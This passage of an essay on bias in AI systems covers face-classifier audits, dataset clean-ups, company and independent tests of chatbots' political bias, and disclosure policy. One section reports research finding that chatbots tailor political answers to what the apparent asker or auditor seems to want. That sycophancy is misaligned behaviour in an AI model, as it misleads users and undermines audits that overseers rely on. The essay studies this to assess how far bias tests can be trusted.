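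The audit probably caused much of this improvement, since IBM and Microsoft both referred to it when they announced their new versions. But nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so we can't tell whether they were improving too. The companies also had an easier task than the developer of an image generator. Each test photograph had a label that the program either matched or didn't, so engineers knew which way to correct the program.

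Two other cases depended on open data. ImageNet is a public collection of labelled photographs, widely used to train image classifiers, and its labels for people included slurs. In 2019 Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen drew attention to them with a website that applied the labels to visitors' selfies. ImageNet's maintainers, who had already begun a review, judged 1,593 of its 2,832 categories of people unsafe and announced that they would remove about 600,000 images. The removal probably had little effect on classifiers, because most were trained on a smaller version with only three categories of people.

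The other case is LAION-5B, which its makers withdrew in December 2023 after David Thiel found links to images of child sexual abuse in it. They released a new version in August 2024 with 2,236 links removed. Thiel could find those links only because the dataset was public. A company with a private dataset might hold the same images without any outsider knowing. But removing 2,236 links from more than five billion barely changes who appears in the pictures.

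Open data led to two data clean-ups, but neither included a measurement of bias in the resulting models. The only measured fall in bias followed a test of outputs.

### Open models that stayed biased

Researchers have reported since at least 2023 that chatbots tend to lean left on political questionnaires. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave three such questionnaires to six newer models, and all six leaned left. Anyone can download the weights of two of them, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1, but public weights made no visible difference in either direction. On the Political Compass Test, scored here from −2 (left) to +2 (right), Llama 4 was closest to the centre at −0.42, and DeepSeek-R1 was furthest from it at −1.23, tied with Google's closed Gemini 2.5 Flash.

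Publishing data hasn't reliably led to fixes either. In 2021, Jesse Dodge and colleagues reported that the word list used to filter C4 removed African American English at a much higher rate than white Americans' English. Four years later, tests by Deas and colleagues suggested that most filters still did something similar. Similarly, xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts in May 2025, and less than two months later the chatbot was praising Hitler.

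Open weights allow someone other than the developer to try to reduce a model's bias. In February 2025 the search company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek-R1 to answer questions that the original censored, and released the result as R1 1776. This helps people who use the new version, but not those who use DeepSeek's own app.

### Bias reduced without openness

OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported less political bias in newer models while keeping their training data and weights secret. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions. It covers 100 topics, with five versions of each question that range from strongly liberal to strongly conservative in wording. GPT-5 graded each answer from 0 to 1 for five faults:

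- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's view
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side
- refusing without a good reason

The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than earlier ones. The change is small on the full scale, because the worst scores for the two older models were only 0.138 and 0.107. Even OpenAI's own reference answers scored above zero. Strongly worded liberal questions biased the answers more than strongly worded conservative ones did.

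OpenAI estimates that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers to real users show any sign of political bias, but most answers have nothing to do with politics. If one answer in 1,000 were political, bias in 0.01% of all answers would mean bias in 10% of the political ones.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tests models with pairs of requests, such as one to argue for Democratic health policy and one to argue for Republican health policy. A model scores badly if it writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other. The test has 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the responses.

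| Model | Even-handedness | Public weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | No |
| Grok 4 | 96% | No |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | No |
| GPT-5 | 89% | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | Yes |

The only model with public weights came last, although one model is too few to generalise about open models. But it was closest to the centre in Törnberg and Schimmel's questionnaires, so the ranking depends heavily on what a test measures. The comparison wasn't quite equal, because Claude, Grok and Llama ran with their system prompts and the other two without one.

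Anthropic began training Claude in early 2024 to show traits such as discussing politics objectively, and it added instructions on even-handedness to the system prompt. Neither method required outside inspection. Users can sometimes get a similar effect through prompting. Harrison (2025) describes a Stanford study in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in chatbots' answers, and reports that many models can be prompted to take a more neutral stance that more users trust.

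Later results are higher. In April 2026 Anthropic reported 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, gives 98.3% without a system prompt, compared with 94.9% for Mythos 5. The score rose mainly because the newer model handled requests for persuasive arguments and funny political stories more evenly. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. Scores from different years aren't strictly comparable, because Anthropic updates the test.

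The system card also reports results on BBQ, the set of questions about people from different groups that Elle used on reward models. When the text didn't settle the question, Mythos 5.1 answered "unknown" essentially every time. When the text did settle it, the model was right 89.9% of the time, up from 84.1% for Mythos 5. Its remaining errors leaned slightly away from stereotypes, because it was a little more likely to answer "unknown" when the correct answer confirmed one.

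### How far the company tests can be trusted

Each company chose the questions, trained the model and used its own model as the main grader. Anthropic checked the grading with GPT-5, which agreed with Claude on 92% of the pairs, while human raters agreed on only 85% in a similar exercise. Claude sometimes graded more strictly than GPT-5. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, it marked down pairs in which both sides received a helpful answer but one was noticeably more persuasive.

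Anthropic published its questions and grading instructions, and outside researchers have since built on them. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) applied the procedure to 11 models in 16 languages, with 12,318 pairs of texts. A Gemini model, used as the judge, marked 14.5% of the pairs as uneven. On gender, immigration and climate change, only 60–75% were even, and all 11 models favoured the same side. When three different judges graded the same pairs, the share graded as even ranged from 85.9% to 97.2%. This range is wider than the gap between GPT-5 and Gemini in Anthropic's table, so small differences between models may reflect little more than the choice of judge.

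Amayuelas and colleagues also had each model write texts for a policy, against it and neutrally, then measured where the neutral texts fell between the other two. Differences related to language accounted for 62% of the systematic variation, and differences between models for only 12%. However, 88% of the total variation wasn't systematic and came from the wording of individual prompts. All the models received the same translated phrases, so some of the effect of language may come from the translation. Even so, a company that tests mainly in American English, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025, learns little about its models' answers in Greek or Thai.

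The asker's apparent identity matters even more. When Törnberg and Schimmel added a line identifying the asker as a conservative Republican, the share of answers closer to Democrats' views fell from 70–77% to 14–43%. A line identifying the asker as a "progressive Democrat" raised it only to 85–93%. Without such a line, the models usually guessed that the asker was a researcher or pollster, and 75% of the time they picked the answer Democrats prefer as the one this person wanted. Part of the well-known left lean may therefore come from fitting answers to what the auditor seems to want.

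ChatGPT can also remember facts from a user's earlier conversations. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports a test in which 160 Americans asked the same questions in their own accounts just before the midterm elections, twice with memory on and twice with it off. With memory on, the answers moved towards the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations, a tiny shift. ChatGPT recommended a candidate in only 2 of 576 answers to questions about how to vote. The results are preliminary. A standard audit with a fresh account couldn't have detected the shift, because the account would have no earlier conversations to remember.

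A safeguard in an app can also hide political bias in the model. Convovo, a research studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, required models to recommend one candidate in each of nearly 500 election races, according to the Ukrainian news report *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* (Сизов, 2026). Through the developer interface, GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97% of its answers and Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92%. The consumer apps declined to answer. OpenAI objected that the test didn't reflect how people use ChatGPT, which is fair, but other companies build products on the same developer interface.

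Independent tests don't always find a political lean. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes about 148,000 texts that six models wrote on 107 Swedish political issues. Most models were near the middle and favoured no party. Grok was the exception, especially on migration, crime and gender.

Together, the company results make it likely that developers can reduce political bias without opening their data or weights. They also show the value of publishing bias tests. Outsiders could check and extend Anthropic's test because the company had published it, whereas OpenAI's article contains only sample questions and a shortened version of the grading instructions.

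### Seeing, understanding and power

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford made the best-known case against relying on transparency in *Seeing without Knowing* (2018). They argue that looking inside a system doesn't guarantee understanding it, and that information achieves little if the people who have it can't make anyone act. A company can also bury the important facts under unimportant ones. They recommend studying the people, institutions and software together rather than the program alone.

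Gender Shades and C4 support the point about power. In both cases, researchers documented a disadvantage for a group that had no authority over the developer. But the makers of face classifiers could lose customers, and the Gender Shades audit compared competitors by name, so a company that did nothing would look worse than its rivals. No customer was choosing between C4 and other datasets based on how they treated African American Language.

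Openness can still be useful despite this objection, because the pressure on IBM and Microsoft began with a published measurement. But the objection does mean that anyone proposing a disclosure should be able to say who will use it and what those users can do if the developer ignores them.

### Disclosures without reasons

Orr argues that more detailed summaries of training data still wouldn't make developers accountable, because they list what a dataset contains without saying why. Datasets grow through improvised decisions, but the documentation written afterwards presents these as an orderly sequence of steps. Readers can't tell that anyone considered alternatives, so the decisions no longer seem open to challenge.

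Documentation can include the rule that web pages needed three Reddit upvotes to be selected, but omit whether anyone compared that threshold with others, or with another measure of quality, and what the comparison showed. An outsider who wants to argue for a different rule needs this information too. Developers could record it as they work, much as scientists keep laboratory notebooks.

For bias, measuring the effect of a decision about training data is usually more useful than knowing the reason for it. A full explanation of why OpenAI filtered DALL·E 2's training data, for example, wouldn't have revealed the filter's effect on pictures of women. Orr also notes that current disclosures give no way to compare how datasets affect different groups of people.

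### Labels that nobody checks

Advocates of AI transparency often compare it to nutrition labels. Shen and colleagues found that enforcement of those labels in the United States has been poor. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration took random samples and found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. It later gave up random checks, and between 1998 and 2008 it obtained only two court injunctions against misleading labels. Competitors can sue one another over false claims, as the juice maker POM Wonderful did with Coca-Cola, but consumers have no federal right to sue.

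Disclosures about AI are harder to check than food labels. A laboratory can measure the vitamin C in juice, but nobody can tell from a model's answers how many documents it was trained on or whether the developer paid its raters fairly. California's law is also weakly enforced. According to Shen and colleagues, penalties would be at most $2,500 per violation, and private plaintiffs would have to show that they lost money because of the missing disclosure itself. By contrast, fines under the EU's AI Act can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

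The threat of fines seems to have persuaded the large companies to file their European summaries. But those summaries omitted the websites the companies had crawled, so enforcement has so far produced little information.

Accurate disclosures can also lead companies to change the wrong thing. After the United States required food makers to declare sesame, more products listed it as an ingredient, because companies are less likely to be penalised for declaring too much than too little. Shen and colleagues expect similar behaviour from AI developers, who could list thousands of sources in no useful order or relabel data instead of improving it. Like sesame on every label, a blanket warning that "outputs may reflect bias" would always be true but wouldn't help people choose between products.

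Disclosure is more likely to change a product when it reports something a company would be embarrassed to leave unchanged, such as a 34-point error gap, than when it describes training data as "publicly available online content."

### Secrets, privacy and lawsuits

A law meant to expose bias can fail because developers have unrelated reasons to resist inspection. One is trade secrets, which xAI is suing California to protect. Copyright is a bigger obstacle for many companies, because owners of books or websites could learn from a disclosed list whom to sue. Shen and colleagues point out that a developer may rationally break a disclosure law with small penalties to avoid a copyright case with large ones.

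Privacy is a more serious concern because it protects people other than the company. Publishing a full dataset would expose personal information that was hard to find when it was scattered across the web. Repairing a bias can also harm privacy. After Gender Shades was published, IBM assembled a more diverse collection of faces from photographs on Flickr, and the people in them hadn't agreed to that use.

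These are good arguments against putting whole datasets online but much weaker ones against publishing counts. The share of women among the doctors in a training set identifies nobody and gives copyright owners no grounds to sue. It might reveal a little to competitors, though probably less than they could learn by testing the product. Where counts aren't enough, an auditor can examine the data in confidence.

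Regulators could also keep evidence from a bias audit out of copyright cases. This would remove some of a company's incentive to hide its training data, but copyright owners would reasonably object that it shielded the company from a legitimate claim.

### What open weights can't explain

Someone who downloads a model's weights gets billions of numbers with no labels. Interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers do, but even a model's own developers find this hard.

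Outsiders usually can't read a stereotype directly from a model's weights, but they can find a cause of bias without fully explaining the mechanism. Naseh and colleagues did so by running DeepSeek-R1 without the app, and Nadkarni and colleagues by changing pronouns in the training documents. For the study of bias, the main benefit of open weights and data is that they make such experiments possible.

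An investigator who has only a model's weights can't tell whether a bias came from web pages, from raters or from another model's synthetic examples. Synthetic examples can pass on traits that nobody would notice by reading them.

### Alternatives to public disclosure

Some other approaches aim to reduce bias more directly. They all need some information from the developer, but usually less than full publication would provide.

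| Approach | How it puts pressure on a developer | What it needs from transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on measured results | The developer must publish, or meet, a figure | The test method, the reference and the results |
| Anti-discrimination law | Someone who was harmed can sue | Notice that a system was used, and records a court can demand |
| Independent audits | An outsider reports what it found | Confidential access to data, checkpoints and controls, and a public verdict |
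| Participation | Affected people help make the choices | Plain descriptions and samples, before the choices are final |

**Duties to publish measured results** already exist for some hiring software. Since 2023, New York City has required employers who use automated hiring tools to have them independently audited each year and to publish the ratio between groups' selection rates. If a tool shortlists 50% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found only 18 published audits. Most applicants therefore had no audit to read, though this doesn't prove that the other employers broke the law, because employers have a lot of freedom to decide whether the law applies to them.

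A similar duty for image generators would need a list of prompts and a stated reference to compare the images with, such as the workforce, and lawmakers would have to choose that reference in public. Developers might then correct only the listed prompts, so a regulator would have to keep some prompts secret. The reporting standards that Allison-Hope and Wallace recommend for AI companies would help, particularly comparability between companies and consistent methods from year to year. OpenAI, which uses a scale from 0 to 1, and Anthropic, which reports percentages, share neither a measure nor a set of questions.

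Anti-discrimination law is strongest where a system affects jobs, housing or loans. A plaintiff can begin a case by showing unequal results, and a court can order the company to hand over documents that it would never publish. But an applicant who doesn't know that software ranked the applications has no reason to sue. In April 2025, President Trump also told US federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal effects alone, though individuals can still bring them. The law offers very little protection against harm from the way a system depicts people. A woman who sees that an image generator draws almost no female doctors hasn't lost a job or a loan, and generally has no claim.

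**Independent audits with confidential access** answer most of the objections about secrecy and privacy. IBM's response to Gender Shades shows why the auditor should be independent. IBM repeated the test on its new product, counting only the guesses its program made with more than 99% confidence, and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women. The outside auditors measured 16.97%. Both figures were correct for what they measured, but a reader who saw only IBM's would have misjudged the product.

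When an auditor gets confidential access, the public has to trust the auditor instead of the company. If the company chooses and pays the auditor, the public needs to know at least what the auditor could see, which tests it ran and what it wasn't allowed to publish.

Participation can affect decisions that the other methods address only afterwards. BigScience, for example, asked language communities which websites to crawl before any model existed. Members of an affected group may disagree with one another, as the three speakers of African American Language who judged C4's texts did, but they can still tell a developer which mistakes matter to them and which reference they would choose. They need information early to influence these decisions. The EU's public summaries appear when a model goes on the market, which is too late for a Punjabi speaker to add pages to its training data, although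 they can still report a bad answer.
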